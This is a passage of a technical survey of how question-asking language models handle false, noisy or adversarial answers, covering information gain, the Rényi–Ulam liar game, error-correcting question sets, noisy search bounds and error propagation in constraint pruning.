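# How language models that ask questions cope with wrong, misleading and adversarial answers

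## Asking questions to find a hidden fact, and the ways an answerer can go wrong

A language model often starts a task without a fact it needs, and can either guess it or ask for it. Researchers mostly study the asking through Twenty Questions, a parlour game in which one player thinks of a thing and the other has up to twenty yes/no questions to identify it. The traditional rules forbid lying. If every answer halves the possibilities, twenty answers are enough to pick one thing out of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576.

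The same exchange occurs in practical work. *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) covers medical diagnosis and troubleshooting as well as the game. In one sample dialogue, a customer reports trouble with a car's brakes. A model acting as a technician asks whether brake fluid is leaking, whether the pads have worn out and whether the pedal feels spongy, then identifies the problem as an overflow of brake fluid. In another, a parent reports that a child's throat turns red and swollen every winter. The model asks whether the child has a runny or stuffy nose, the parent says yes, and the model suggests allergic rhinitis. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) treats a vague request for a computer program in the same way. The model proposes test cases, the user confirms or rejects each one, and the answers narrow down which program the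 user wants.

The questioner asks the questions and, in this report, is usually a language model. The answerer replies and may be a person, another language model or an ordinary program; many papers call it the "oracle". The target is the hidden item, disease, fault or intention that the questioner must identify. The candidate set contains the possibilities that the questioner has not ruled out.

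### Eight candidates, three questions

*Learning to Ask Informative Questions* (Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi, 2024) used sets of eight candidates to train a model to ask better questions. A set of that size could contain four birds (owl, eagle, duck, swan) and four fruits (lemon, banana, cherry, strawberry), with the lemon as the target. The questioner asks whether the target is a bird, hears no, and rules out the birds. It then asks whether the fruit is yellow, hears yes, and rules out the cherry and the strawberry. Finally, it asks whether the fruit tastes sour and hears yes, which leaves only the lemon.

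Each of these questions is an even split, a yes/no question that divides the candidate set in half. Striking out every candidate that conflicts with an answer, and never restoring it, is called hard elimination.

Three yes/no answers can come in eight sequences, and each sequence leads to exactly one of the eight items, so none is left over to indicate a mistake. If the answerer had wrongly agreed that the thing was a bird, the questioner would have gone on to sort owls from ducks and finished on a bird with the same confidence. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026) uses a game of this kind, in which a model must find one paragraph among N with exactly log₂ N questions. Potash notes that the questioner cannot tell a mistaken answer from a correct one, and that a mistake eliminates the target without the questioner noticing, so it goes on reasoning about the remaining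 paragraphs.

### What a question is worth

Information theory supplies a measure of how good a question is. Entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that candidate i is the target. With eight equally likely candidates every pᵢ is 1/8, and H comes to 3 bits. An even split leaves four candidates and 2 bits, whichever way the answer goes. The next leaves 1 bit, and the last leaves none.

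A questioner has to choose its question before it hears the answer, so it needs to average over the possible answers. Expected information gain is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer, with each possible answer weighted by its probability. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) credits the measure to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who proposed it in 1956 for choosing experiments.

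Suppose the questioner opens with "Is it the owl?" One time in eight the answer is yes and no uncertainty remains. Seven times in eight it is no, which leaves seven candidates and log₂ 7, or 2.81, bits. The average is 2.46 bits, so the question gains only 0.54 of a bit. The same sum for every possible division of the eight gives these figures:

| Division of the eight candidates | Average entropy afterwards (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
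|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 and 5 | 2.05 | 0.95 |
| 2 and 6 | 2.19 | 0.81 |
| 1 and 7 | 2.46 | 0.54 |
| 0 and 8 | 3.00 | 0.00 |

The even split wins because a surprising answer is valuable but rare. A yes to the owl question would bring all 3 bits at once, but the far likelier no brings only 0.19. Hu and colleagues prove that when the target fixes the answer, the expected gain reduces to

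−p_yes log₂ p_yes − p_no log₂ p_no,

where p_yes and p_no are the probabilities of the two answers. This expression peaks at one bit, when both are one half. Kobalczyk and colleagues extend the point to questions with more than two possible answers: if the replies are truthful and the candidates equally likely, the best question divides the candidates into equal groups. More groups bring more information, up to the absurd case of reading out the whole list and asking which item it is.

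Bellala, Bhavnani and Scott (2009) explain in *Group-based Query Learning for rapid diagnosis in time-critical situations* that the average number of yes/no questions needed to find an item is at least the entropy of the candidate set. The two are equal only if every question splits the remaining candidates into two equally likely groups. For eight equally likely items, the lowest possible average is therefore three questions.

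A question should balance the probabilities of yes and no, not the number of candidates on each side. Hu and colleagues give an example with three candidates whose probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Asking whether the answer is the most likely candidate separates one candidate from the other two, but it gains a full bit of information because yes and no are equally probable. Choosing a question by counting candidates gives the right one only when all candidates are equally likely.

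### A planner built on the even split

Uncertainty of Thoughts (February 2024) used this arithmetic to build a planner for models of the GPT-4 generation. At each turn, the language model receives the dialogue so far and the current set of candidates, and proposes three questions. For each question, the planner uses a separate prompt to have a model sort the candidates by whether the answer would be yes or no. It then repeats both steps on each smaller set, with new questions, until it has a tree three steps deep.

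Every simulated question receives a reward. The planner adds up the rewards along each path and works back from the leaves of the tree to its root, weighting the two answers by their probabilities and the follow-up questions equally. It asks the answerer the question with the highest expected total, deletes the candidates that conflict with the reply, and starts again. If the model isn't given a list of candidates, it writes a provisional one and revises it during the dialogue.

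The reward is the expected information gain divided by 1 + |p_yes − p_no| / λ, with λ set at 0.4. The divisor strengthens the preference for even splits. On the eight items, a four-four split still scores 1, but a three-five split drops from 0.95 to 0.59 and a one-seven split from 0.54 to 0.19. The prompt also instructs the model to keep the counts of yes and no within one of each other.

Hu and colleagues concede that hard elimination is a simplification. A patient who has no fever may still have COVID-19, so the answer should make that disease less likely without ruling it out. In *BED-LLM* (2025), Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues list Uncertainty of Thoughts among several methods that treat the answer as certain once the target is known and, in effect, just look for the question that splits the candidates most evenly. Newer methods relax this assumption. For example, the prompt in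 *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) has a model assign probabilities to "yes", "no" and "maybe" for each candidate.

### If the target is not random

The case for the even split assumes that every answer is true and that the target was chosen at random, with each candidate equally likely. Papers tend to adopt both assumptions in passing. In Uncertainty of Thoughts, Hu and colleagues prompt the answerer in Twenty Questions to answer "truthfully", and they chose equal odds because they had no better information. Mazzaccara and colleagues list equal odds among the limitations of their work. Kobalczyk and colleagues note in a footnote that people may answer wrongly or say that they don't know, but leave these cases out of the model for simplicity.

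In *Game of Thought*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) criticize the assumption of a random target. They argue that real diseases and faults are unlikely to be equally common, and that often nobody knows the true frequencies. Whether this matters depends on how one scores a strategy. Average-case performance is the number of questions averaged over all targets, each weighted by how often it comes up, while worst-case performance is the number of questions for whichever target needs the most.

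Even with eight items, the strategy with the best average may not have the best worst case. Suppose the target is the lemon half the time and the other seven items share the remaining half equally. The strategy with the best average asks about the lemon first and needs 2.43 questions on average, but it needs four for six of the other seven items. Three even splits find any item, so that strategy has a higher average but never needs a fourth question. It is a minimax strategy, which means it makes the worst case as good as possible. Cui and colleagues prove that even splits are minimax whenever the number of candidates is a power of two and the questioner may ask anything, including clumsy questions such as whether the target is item 1 or item 3. Questions that a patient or a motorist could answer seldom divide the candidates so evenly.

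The worst case matters most when somebody is trying to cause it. A truthful adversary never lies but chooses the target, or how little to reveal, to prolong the search. For example, a player might pick "glass micropipette" because the opponent always works through household objects first, and then answer every question correctly. Withholding information can also prolong the search. In *MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026), language models play difficult patients. In one script, the model plays a patient with positional vertigo, a form of dizziness brought on by moving the head, and must conceal how briefly each attack lasts.

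Minimax planning over targets does not protect against false answers. Cui and colleagues explicitly assume that the player who picks the item cannot lie and that the model which answers makes no mistakes. Without these assumptions, the guarantee of three questions does not ensure that the right item is found. After one false reply about birds, the even splits still end in three questions, but on the wrong item, whatever the target was.

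### If the answers are not all true

False answers come in several kinds, and a remedy for one may not work against another. Random noise makes each answer wrong independently with a fixed probability. A language model that answers questions can behave roughly like this because it chooses its words partly by chance. For example, it may say yes once and no the next time when asked whether a dinosaur is living, a question that Mazzaccara and colleagues found hard to settle with a plain yes or no. However, in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), disagreements between answering models and a human annotator clustered around category boundaries and questions that only partly applied, so the chance of error varied between questions. When errors are independent, repeating a question helps. If one answer in ten is wrong, the majority of three replies is wrong less than 3% of the time.

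An error is persistent if asking the same question again gets the same wrong answer. Bellala and colleagues consider emergency crews who must identify a toxic chemical from its victims' symptoms. A responder under stress who misjudges whether a symptom is present will enter the same wrong answer however often the software asks. *Clustering with Noisy Queries* (2017) models such errors by assuming that the answer to each question is wrong with some probability below one half, and that repeating the question always gets the same answer. A vote among several independent people can lower that probability.

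A liar with a budget may give false answers on purpose, up to an agreed limit on their number or share. The standard example is a puzzle by the mathematician Stanisław Ulam, which *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (2007) restates. One player thinks of a whole number between one and a million and may lie once while the other asks questions to find it. Unlike a noisy answerer, this player can save the lie for when it does the most damage. The limit makes the search tractable, and the mathematics of searching with lies starts from it.

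A fabricating answerer invents details that point towards a particular wrong conclusion. Luo and colleagues suggest a second script in which the patient with positional vertigo falsely reports slurred speech and blurred vision, symptoms of a transient ischaemic attack, or mini-stroke. They class this as polluting the doctor's information, whereas hiding the length of the attacks only leaves it incomplete. The invented symptoms all support the same diagnosis, while independent errors favour no particular candidate and tend to contradict each other as the number of questions grows. A doctor who follows up the invented symptoms with more questions about strokes may therefore collect more false evidence for a stroke.

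## The mathematics of searching when some answers are false

A single lie makes the three even splits that found the lemon lead to a wrong item. If the eight items are numbered in binary, the questioner can ask about one binary digit, or bit, at a time. Suppose the numbers are as follows: owl 000, eagle 001, duck 010, swan 011, lemon 100, banana 101, cherry 110 and strawberry 111. If the target is the lemon and the answerer lies about the first bit, the questioner writes down 000 and names the owl. A lie about the second bit leads to the cherry, and a lie about the third leads to the banana. Changing any one bit gives another item's number, so the questioner always names a wrong item and can't detect the mistake from the answers.

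### Six questions that survive one lie

A questioner can notice a lie only if the true answers have to fit together in some way. Three extra questions bring this about. Each asks for the exclusive-or of two bits, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. These are the true answers for each item, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

| Item | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | 1 xor 2 | 1 xor 3 | 2 xor 3 |
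|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eagle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Duck | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Swan | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lemon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Banana | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cherry | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Strawberry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any two rows differ in at least three places. Items that differ in one bit, like the lemon and the owl, also differ in the two exclusive-ors that include that bit, which makes three differences. Items that differ in two bits, like the lemon and the duck, also differ in the two exclusive-ors that pair a changed bit with the unchanged one, which makes four. Items that differ in all three bits, like the lemon and the swan, have the same exclusive-ors, so they differ in three places.

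One lie therefore leaves the answers different from the target's row in one place and from every other row in at least two. If the answerer lies about the lemon's first bit, the questioner receives 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. That differs from the lemon's row in one place and from the owl's in two, so the questioner names the lemon. *Searching games with errors* (Pelc, 2002) gives the general rule for questions fixed in advance. To guarantee finding the target despite up to e lies, every two rows must differ in at least 2e + 1 places. These six questions can't guarantee that with two lies. If the answerer lies about the lemon's first two bits, the answers differ from the swan's row in only one place, so the questioner names the swan.

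The more obvious remedy is to ask about each bit twice, and a third time if the two replies disagree. One lie can spoil only one pair, so this takes at most seven questions. Dhagat, Gács and Winkler (1991), in *On Playing “Twenty Questions” with a Liar*, prove a general bound which implies that seven is the minimum for anyone who asks only about single bits. If the questioner must also fix the whole list in advance, the minimum is nine. The exclusive-ors save questions because each one checks two bits at once.

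A questioner who hears each answer before asking the next question can also find the target in six questions, and needs no exclusive-ors. Suppose three ordinary splits lead to the lemon. The fourth question is "Is it the lemon?" If the answer is yes, as it always is when the answerer is honest, the search ends after four questions, because the target could be something else only if the answerer had lied twice. If the answer is no, exactly one of the four answers is false. The target is the owl, the cherry or the banana if the lie was the first, second or third answer respectively, and the lemon if it was the fourth. The answerer has no lies left, so two more even splits identify the target.

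### The Rényi–Ulam game and its counting bound

Mathematicians call this kind of search the Rényi–Ulam game. Pelc traces it to a 1961 paper by Alfréd Rényi, who supposed that a given percentage of the answers are wrong because the answerer misunderstands the question or doesn't know certain facts. Rényi was thinking of diagnosing machines with a faulty part and patients whose test results mislead the doctor. Ulam asked the question about a million numbers in his 1976 autobiography, apparently without knowing of Rényi's work. For years most papers on the subject cited only Ulam.

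*Block coding with noiseless feedback* (Berlekamp, 1964) approached the problem from telecommunications. A sender transmits bits over a line that corrupts some of them, and the receiver reports back over an error-free line. Each bit amounts to a yes/no answer, and the sender learns from each report which question comes next. A questioning strategy that works despite e lies is therefore also a way to send messages that works despite e corrupted bits, and vice versa. Pelc thought practical cases of deliberate lying were hard to find outside wartime, but language models have since been scripted to play patients who invent symptoms.

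A simple count shows how many questions one lie must cost. Suppose that a strategy always finds the target among n items within q questions, although the answerer may lie once. For any given target the answerer can produce q + 1 different sequences of answers: an honest one, and one for each question at which the lie could fall. These sequences differ even if the questions depend on earlier answers, because any two of them part at the first lie. No sequence may fit two targets, or the questioner couldn't tell which was right. Only 2^q sequences of q yes/no answers exist, so

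n(q + 1) ≤ 2^q.

For eight items, five questions are too few, since 8 × 6 = 48 is more than 2⁵ = 32. Six questions pass the test, since 8 × 7 = 56 is less than 2⁶ = 64. For a million numbers, 24 questions are too few because 25 million sequences are needed and only 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 are available. With 25 questions, 26 million sequences are needed and 2²⁵ = 33,554,432 are available, so 25 pass the test.

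The count proves that 24 questions are too few, but a strategy is needed to show that 25 are enough. Earlier results had left open whether the minimum was 25 or 26, and Pelc proved in 1987 that it is 25. A variant of the method in *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* starts by extending the range to 2²⁰ numbers and asking about the twenty bits in turn. One number, x, then fits every answer, and twenty others fit all but one. The 21st question is whether the target is x or one of five numbers chosen from the twenty.

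- If the answer is no, the five drop out, because they now conflict with two answers. The other fifteen and x remain, each in conflict with exactly one answer. The lie is spent, and four honest splits find the target among these sixteen.
- If the answer is yes, the other fifteen drop out. The questioner then asks whether the target is x. A yes ends the search after 22 questions. A no leaves six candidates and a spent lie, and three more questions finish the job.

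By contrast, asking about every bit twice, with one tie-break, would take up to 41 questions.

The counting bound cannot always be achieved. For three items it allows four questions, since 3 × 5 = 15 is less than 16, but the true minimum is five because three candidates do not divide evenly and the answerer can exploit the imbalance. For sixteen items, seven questions meet the bound exactly, since 16 × 8 = 128 = 2⁷. The website Theorem of the Day describes seven fixed questions that suffice, based on a code by Richard Hamming. The six questions about birds and fruits are a shortened version of that code.

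Each lie after the first adds fewer questions than the first did. According to Pelc, finding one number among a million takes 29 questions with two lies, 33 with three and 36 with four. For a small number of lies k, finding one of n numbers takes roughly log₂ n + k log₂ log₂ n questions. *The entropy of lies* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2018) explains that the second term arises because the questioner ends up knowing which answers were false as well as the target. Identifying one false answer among q takes about log₂ q bits, and q is about log₂ n. The paper also extends the formula to targets that are not equally likely, and *Sequence prediction under a lying oracle* (2026) restates the same extra term for a target of any given probability.

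Dagan and colleagues also show how a lie can be detected from later answers. Suppose the questioner searches for a number by asking whether it is below some value, and the answerer falsely says it is above 500. Every later question concerns values above 500, so the honest answer to each is "below". In an honest search for a randomly placed number, r identical answers in a row have a probability of only 2^−r, so a long run suggests an earlier lie. When such a run appears, their method goes back and repeats the suspect question until a majority settles the answer.

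The count also applies to questions with more than two answers. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) describes a test in which a model must find one heavy coin among 100 using a balance that may give one false result in every ten weighings. Each weighing has three possible outcomes, so a false result can take two forms at each of q weighings, and the condition becomes 100(2q + 1) ≤ 3^q. The model therefore needs at least seven weighings, compared with five on a balance that is always correct.

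### Berlekamp's weights

The 21st question in the search for a million numbers was not an even split, and a questioner needs some rule for finding such questions. Berlekamp's rule gives each candidate a weight, which is the number of ways in which the remaining answers could turn out if that candidate were the target. With q questions left and l lies still possible for that candidate, the weight is

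C(q, 0) + C(q, 1) + … + C(q, l),

where C(q, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the q answers will be false. If the answerer may lie once, a candidate that fits every answer so far weighs q + 1. A candidate that conflicts with one answer weighs 1, since all the remaining answers would have to be true. A candidate that conflicts with two weighs nothing.

Every possible continuation begins with either a yes or a no, so the total weight before a question equals the weight that would remain after a yes plus the weight that would remain after a no. In *Coping with Errors in Binary Search Procedures*, Rivest, Meyer and colleagues use this to describe the worst possible answerer, who always gives the answer that leaves the greater weight. The questioner's best strategy is the minimax rule of making the two weights equal, which minimises the larger one. Only one candidate may remain at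 the end, and each question can at best halve the weight, so if the total exceeds 2^q with q questions left, the questioner cannot be sure of winning against this answerer.

In the eight-item example, three splits have pointed to the lemon and three questions are left. The lemon has a weight of 4, and the owl, the cherry and the banana have a weight of 1 each, for a total of 7. The next answer must leave a total of at most 4, because two questions can't handle more. "Is it the lemon?" meets this limit, since a yes leaves 3 and a no leaves 4. "Is it the owl?" is a bad question, because a no leaves the lemon with 3 and the cherry and the banana with 1 each, for a total of 5.

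With a million numbers, it is a mistake to ask about the leading candidate, x, right after the twenty questions that determine its bits. At that point x has weight 6, the twenty other candidates have weight 1 each, and five questions remain. If the questioner asks whether the target is x and hears no, 21 candidates are left, but four questions can separate only 16. Asking whether the target is x or one of five other candidates leaves a total weight of 10 after a yes and 16 after a no, both within that limit.

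If the answerer cannot lie, every candidate has weight 1, so balancing the weights means dividing the candidates in half, as in the minimax strategy of Cui and colleagues. Berlekamp's rule also handles false answers, but the questioner must set the maximum number of lies in advance. An answerer who tells one more lie than that can lead the questioner to a wrong item.

The rule also assumes that the questioner can ask about any set of candidates. Some restrictions add few or no questions. If the questioner may only ask whether the number is smaller than some value, 25 questions are still enough for a million numbers and one lie. Limiting the size of the set adds many more questions. *On the Rényi–Ulam Game with Restricted Size Queries* (Fraknói, Márton and colleagues, 2021) studies a questioner who may name at most k items at a time. When k is 1, every question has the form "Is it the owl?",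 and n items and l lies take (l + 1)n − 1 questions. With one lie, eight items then need 15 questions instead of six.

### When a fixed share of the answers may be false

A fixed number of lies becomes less realistic as a conversation gets longer, so mathematicians have also studied answerers who may lie in a fixed share of their answers. Spencer and Winkler (1992), in *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, found that the share of lies a questioner can tolerate depends on the rules of the game. Below that threshold, the number of questions needed grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of candidates, while above it, no number of questions guarantees success once there are enough candidates.

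| Rules for the answerer | Share of lies below which the questioner can win |
|---|---|
| Sees the whole list of questions before answering | 1/4 |
| Answers each question before seeing the next, with a limit on the total | 1/3 |
| Answers each question before seeing the next, with a limit that holds at every moment | 1/2 |

The second threshold goes back to Berlekamp's thesis and also appears in the exact figures for a million numbers. When the number of lies, e, is at least nine, the minimum is 3e + 26 questions, so a hundred lies require 326. As the number of lies grows, their share of the answers approaches one third but never reaches it.

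All three limits exist because an answerer who is allowed enough false answers can make two targets look alike. If the questions are fixed in advance, some pair of candidates must have true answers that differ on no more than about half of them. This is because a question separates the most pairs when it divides the n candidates in half, and even then the true answers differ for only n²/4 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is slightly more than half when n is large. An answerer who has read the list of questions can find such a pair, then give one candidate's answers to half of the questions on which the two differ and the other candidate's answers to the rest. Whichever of the two is the target, no more than about a quarter of the answers are false.

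The argument for one third needs only three candidates. Suppose the questioner has nine questions, the answerer may lie three times, and the candidates are a lemon, an owl and a cherry. For any yes/no question, at least two of the three share the same true answer. The answerer gives that answer, so each reply conflicts with at most one candidate. If one candidate, say the cherry, reaches three conflicts, the answerer ignores it from then on and considers only the other two. When the lemon and the owl call for different answers, the answerer gives the one that conflicts with whichever has fewer conflicts so far. The cherry's first three conflicts used three of the nine replies, so the lemon and the owl have at most six conflicts between them. Because the answerer always adds to the lower count, neither has more than three. Both therefore fit the rules, and the questioner cannot tell which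 is correct.

Better reasoning would not help a person or a language model, because the record of answers is the same for both targets. The questioner can only guess or look for evidence from another source.

Hearing each answer before asking the next question raises the threshold from a quarter to a third because the questioner can concentrate on the candidates that still fit. Gupta, Guruswami and Zhang (2022), in *Binary Error-Correcting Codes with Minimal Noiseless Feedback*, explain the strategy that Spencer and Winkler used. The questioner ranks the candidates by how many answers they conflict with, fewest first, and asks whether the target is at an odd position in the ranking. Whatever the reply, the top three candidates' combined conflicts rise by about one. If the answerer may lie in less than a third of the replies, three candidates cannot all stay within the limit to the end, and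 further questions separate the last two. Gupta and colleagues also prove that the questioner can send questions in batches instead of waiting for each answer. A fixed number of batches is enough for any number of candidates, but that number must grow as the share of lies approaches one third.

The threshold of one half applies when the limit on the share of lies holds at every point in the game. With a limit of 40%, for example, the first two answers must be true, because a single lie would make the share 50% or more. If the limit applied only to the game as a whole, the answerer could start a game of a hundred questions with forty lies in a row. Pelc cites a result by Ryan Borgstrom and Rao Kosaraju that even under this looser limit, for any share of lies below one half, the questioner can narrow the target down to a small group whose size does not grow with the number of candidates.

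The thresholds assume that the questioner may ask about any set of candidates. Questions that each ask about a single bit of a number tolerate far fewer lies. Each of a million numbers can be written in twenty bits, so in any fixed list of such questions, at least one bit comes up in no more than a twentieth of them. If the answerer says yes to half of the questions about that bit and no to the other half, two numbers remain equally possible, even though only about 2.5% of the answers are lies. Dhagat and colleagues prove that, for any fixed share of lies above zero, bit questions fail once there are enough candidates, even if the questioner hears each answer before asking the next question.

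### What random noise costs

Random errors are easier to handle than a liar's because they aren't chosen to mislead. But their number has no upper limit, and even ten wrong answers in a row are possible, though unlikely. The questioner therefore has to accept a high probability of success instead of certainty.

Suppose there are 1,024 candidates and each answer is wrong with probability ε = 10%, a round figure, since language models' error rates vary with the question. Ten questions that each halve the candidates find the target only if all ten answers are true, which has probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the questioner asks each question three times and takes the majority answer, the error rate per question falls to 2.8%, and the search succeeds with probability 0.972¹⁰, or 75%. This takes thirty questions, or about 22 on average if the questioner skips the third asking whenever the first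 two answers agree. Asking each question five times raises the probability of success to 92% but takes fifty questions.

The count that gave the bound for one lie also gives the cost of noise. In a long series of q answers, about εq are false. The number of ways to place that many errors among q answers is roughly 2^(qH(ε)), where

H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

is the entropy of a single error. Each of the N candidates can therefore produce about 2^(qH(ε)) likely sequences, and if the questioner is to tell the candidates apart, these must fit among the 2^q possible ones. So N × 2^(qH(ε)) can't be much larger than 2^q, and taking logarithms gives

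q ≈ log₂ N / (1 − H(ε)).

The quantity 1 − H(ε) is what information theorists call the capacity of the channel, the most that one noisy answer can tell on average. An honest answer to an even split brings one bit. With 10% noise, the questioner also remains uncertain whether the answer was true, which costs 0.47 of a bit and leaves 0.53. Ten bits then take about 19 questions. The table compares this limit with the simpler methods for 1,024 candidates:

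| Error rate | Success with ten splits | Success asking each three times | Bits per answer | Limit from the formula (questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 99.7% | 0.92 | 10.9 |
| 5% | 60% | 93% | 0.71 | 14.0 |
| 10% | 35% | 75% | 0.53 | 18.8 |
| 20% | 11% | 33% | 0.28 | 36.0 |
| 30% | 3% | 9% | 0.12 | 84.2 |

Rényi derived this number of questions in 1961 for questions about randomly chosen sets. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) notes that it is necessary and sufficient even when the questioner may only compare the target with known values. The formula is exact only as the number of candidates approaches infinity, and a search among a thousand takes somewhat more questions. In *Noisy searching*, Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021) give a method in which the number of extra questions grows roughly with the square root of log N. The method keeps a running weight for every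 candidate and deletes none. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) gives a lower bound on the number of comparison questions, with a separate term for the required reliability. For 1,024 candidates, 10% noise and a 95% chance of success, the bound's main terms come to about 21 questions on average. A questioner who repeats each question until two replies agree asks about as many but succeeds only three times in four.

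Repeating questions becomes less efficient, relative to better methods, as the number of candidates grows. A search through a million candidates takes twenty splits, and asking each question three times succeeds only 57% of the time. To keep the overall risk constant, the questioner has to repeat each question more often as the number of questions rises. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) puts the total for N candidates at about log N × log(log N / δ), where δ is the acceptable risk of failure, whereas the total for the better methods grows only with log N. Repetition wastes questions because the questioner treats all answers alike, repeating a question even where later answers have already confirmed the first reply.

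A questioner can in principle find the target at any rate of random noise below one half. At 40%, the formula gives about 344 questions for 1,024 candidates. But no questioner can be sure of finding the target if a liar may falsify 40% of the answers in total. With 40% random noise, the target fits about 60% of the answers in the long run, while a candidate that differs from it on half of the questions fits only about 50%. But a liar can choose the errors so that one wrong candidate fits just as well as the target.

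### Why repetition fails against persistent errors

Repeating a question does not help when errors are persistent, meaning that the same question always gets the same answer. Suppose a search uses ten questions to narrow down the candidates, and each question has an independent 10% chance of getting a false answer. All ten answers will be correct 35% of the time, however often the questioner repeats each question.

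Asking different questions can help when repeating one would only produce the same wrong answer. Pelc studied a version of the game in which errors come from a permanent fault of this kind, so the questioner may never repeat a question or ask its negation. With one lie and more than three candidates, the questioner needs no more questions than in the ordinary game. The six questions about the birds and fruits are allowed in Pelc's version because no two of them are the same or opposite. If the answerer always answers one of them wrongly and the other five truthfully, the questioner still finds the lemon.

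Exclusive-ors make awkward questions, though. With the numbering used here, the first bit shows whether the item is a fruit, and the second shows whether it is a water bird or a red fruit. Their exclusive-or can be worded tolerably as "Is it a water bird or a yellow fruit?" But the exclusive-or of the second and third bits is true of the eagle, the duck, the banana and the cherry, which have nothing obvious in common, so the questioner has to read out the list or ask whether exactly one of two statements is true. A patient could easily be confused by a question such as "Is it true that you have either a fever or a cough, but not both?"

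A confusing question may also produce more errors. The formula for random noise assumes the same error rate for every question, but if complicated wording raises the rate from 10% to 20%, the most information an answer can carry falls from 0.53 bits to 0.28. The questioner may then learn more from a plain question than from a complicated one that divides the possibilities more evenly. *Twenty Questions with Random Error* (Zhou and Hero, 2025) reviews work on answerers whose chance of replying wrongly, or of declining to reply, depends on the question.

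The six questions also fail if the answerer holds a false belief and reasons from it consistently. Suppose the answerer is thinking of the lemon but believes that it is not a fruit. The first answer is then false, and so are the answers to the two exclusive-or questions that involve the first bit. The questioner receives six noes, which match the owl's row, and detects no error. The code protects against one slip in six separate answers, but this false belief has changed three of them.

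## How one wrong answer spreads to questions never asked

An answerer who believes that a lemon is not a fruit gives several false answers that all follow from that mistake. Similarly, if a questioner accepts a false answer and infers others from it, those may be false too, even though the answerer never gave them.

The danger is greatest in systems that settle many related yes/no facts instead of finding a single target. In entity resolution, for example, a system decides which records in a file refer to the same thing, such as differently worded citations of one paper. A thousand records form nearly half a million pairs, so systems save questions by constraint pruning, skipping any question whose answer follows from earlier ones. If A and B are the same, then A and C are the same if B and C are the same, and different if B and C are different. Wang, Li and colleagues (2014) applied both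 rules to questions for paid online workers in *Leveraging Transitive Relations for Crowdsourced Joins*. One paper in their data had 102 records, which form 5,151 pairs, but 101 answers of "same" are enough to join them all.

Language-model systems now use the same idea. *BlitzRank* (Agrawal, Nguyen and Kiela, 2026) ranks documents by asking a model to compare a few at a time and skipping comparisons whose results follow from earlier ones, which uses 25–40% fewer tokens than comparable methods. This pruning treats each answer as final, as hard elimination does. The paper's analysis assumes that the model has fixed preferences and always reports them, while Wang and colleagues assume that every answer is correct.

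*How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* (Gui and Shen, 2026) gives a small example. Records A, B and C all describe one publication. The model correctly says that A and B are the same, then wrongly says that B and C are different. The system concludes that A and C are different and skips that question, which saves one query but leaves it with two wrong decisions. The skipped question was the only one that could have exposed the mistake. A correct answer to it would have left only one wrong decision and made the three answers inconsistent.

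### Measuring the damage

Gui and Shen define single-error damage as the number of facts that end up wrong when exactly one answer is false, averaged over the order of the questions if that order is random. In the example, the false answer about B and C causes damage of 2 if that question comes first or second. If the question comes last, the damage is 0, because the two correct answers already determine the third and the system never asks. The average over a random order is therefore 4/3.

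Suppose each answer is wrong independently with a small probability ε. The probability of two or more errors is of order ε², so when ε is small enough, nearly all the expected harm comes from single errors. The expected number of wrong facts is then close to ε times the sum of the damages for all n questions, which is called the first-order risk. A system that asks all n questions and keeps every answer would have εn wrong facts on average, so dividing the first-order risk by εn gives the average damage per wrong answer, or amplification. For the three records it is 4/3, so pruning raises the expected number of wrong decisions by a third.

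### Why simple implications add no risk

Pruning does not always raise the risk. Suppose the target is a lemon and the system has three questions: "Is it an owl?", "Is it a bird?" and "Is it an animal?" An owl is a bird and a bird is an animal, so a false yes to the owl question would make all three facts wrong. But if either of the other questions comes earlier, a correct no rules out the owl, and the system skips the owl question and avoids the false answer. In a random order, the owl question comes first one time in three. Three facts are then wrong, and otherwise none are, so the average is one wrong fact.

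The same balance holds for any number of facts. An error that would change k facts takes effect only if its question comes before the questions about the other k − 1, which has probability 1/k. The expected number of facts changed is therefore k × 1/k = 1. Gui and Shen prove this for all rules that involve at most two facts, including contradictions such as "nothing is both a bird and a fruit".

The result depends on the random order of the questions. A system that always asks the narrowest question first accepts every false yes and infers a yes to the broader questions from it. Starting with the broadest question blocks a false yes about the owl, but if the target really is an owl, a false no to "Is it an animal?" makes all three facts wrong.

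Even when the questions are asked in random order, pruning removes a chance to correct mistakes. A system that asked all three questions about the lemon would get one yes and two noes. The closest consistent set of answers is three noes, so the system could overrule the false yes. Gui and Shen show that choosing the closest consistent set removes any single error that would change three or more facts.

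### When rules share a premise

The balance fails when rules combine two premises. Suppose a system has to determine whether a bat is a bird, whether birds have feathers and whether a bat has feathers. The rule is that if a bat is a bird and birds have feathers, then a bat has feathers. Similar rules cover beaks, eggs and so on, and all share the premise that a bat is a bird.

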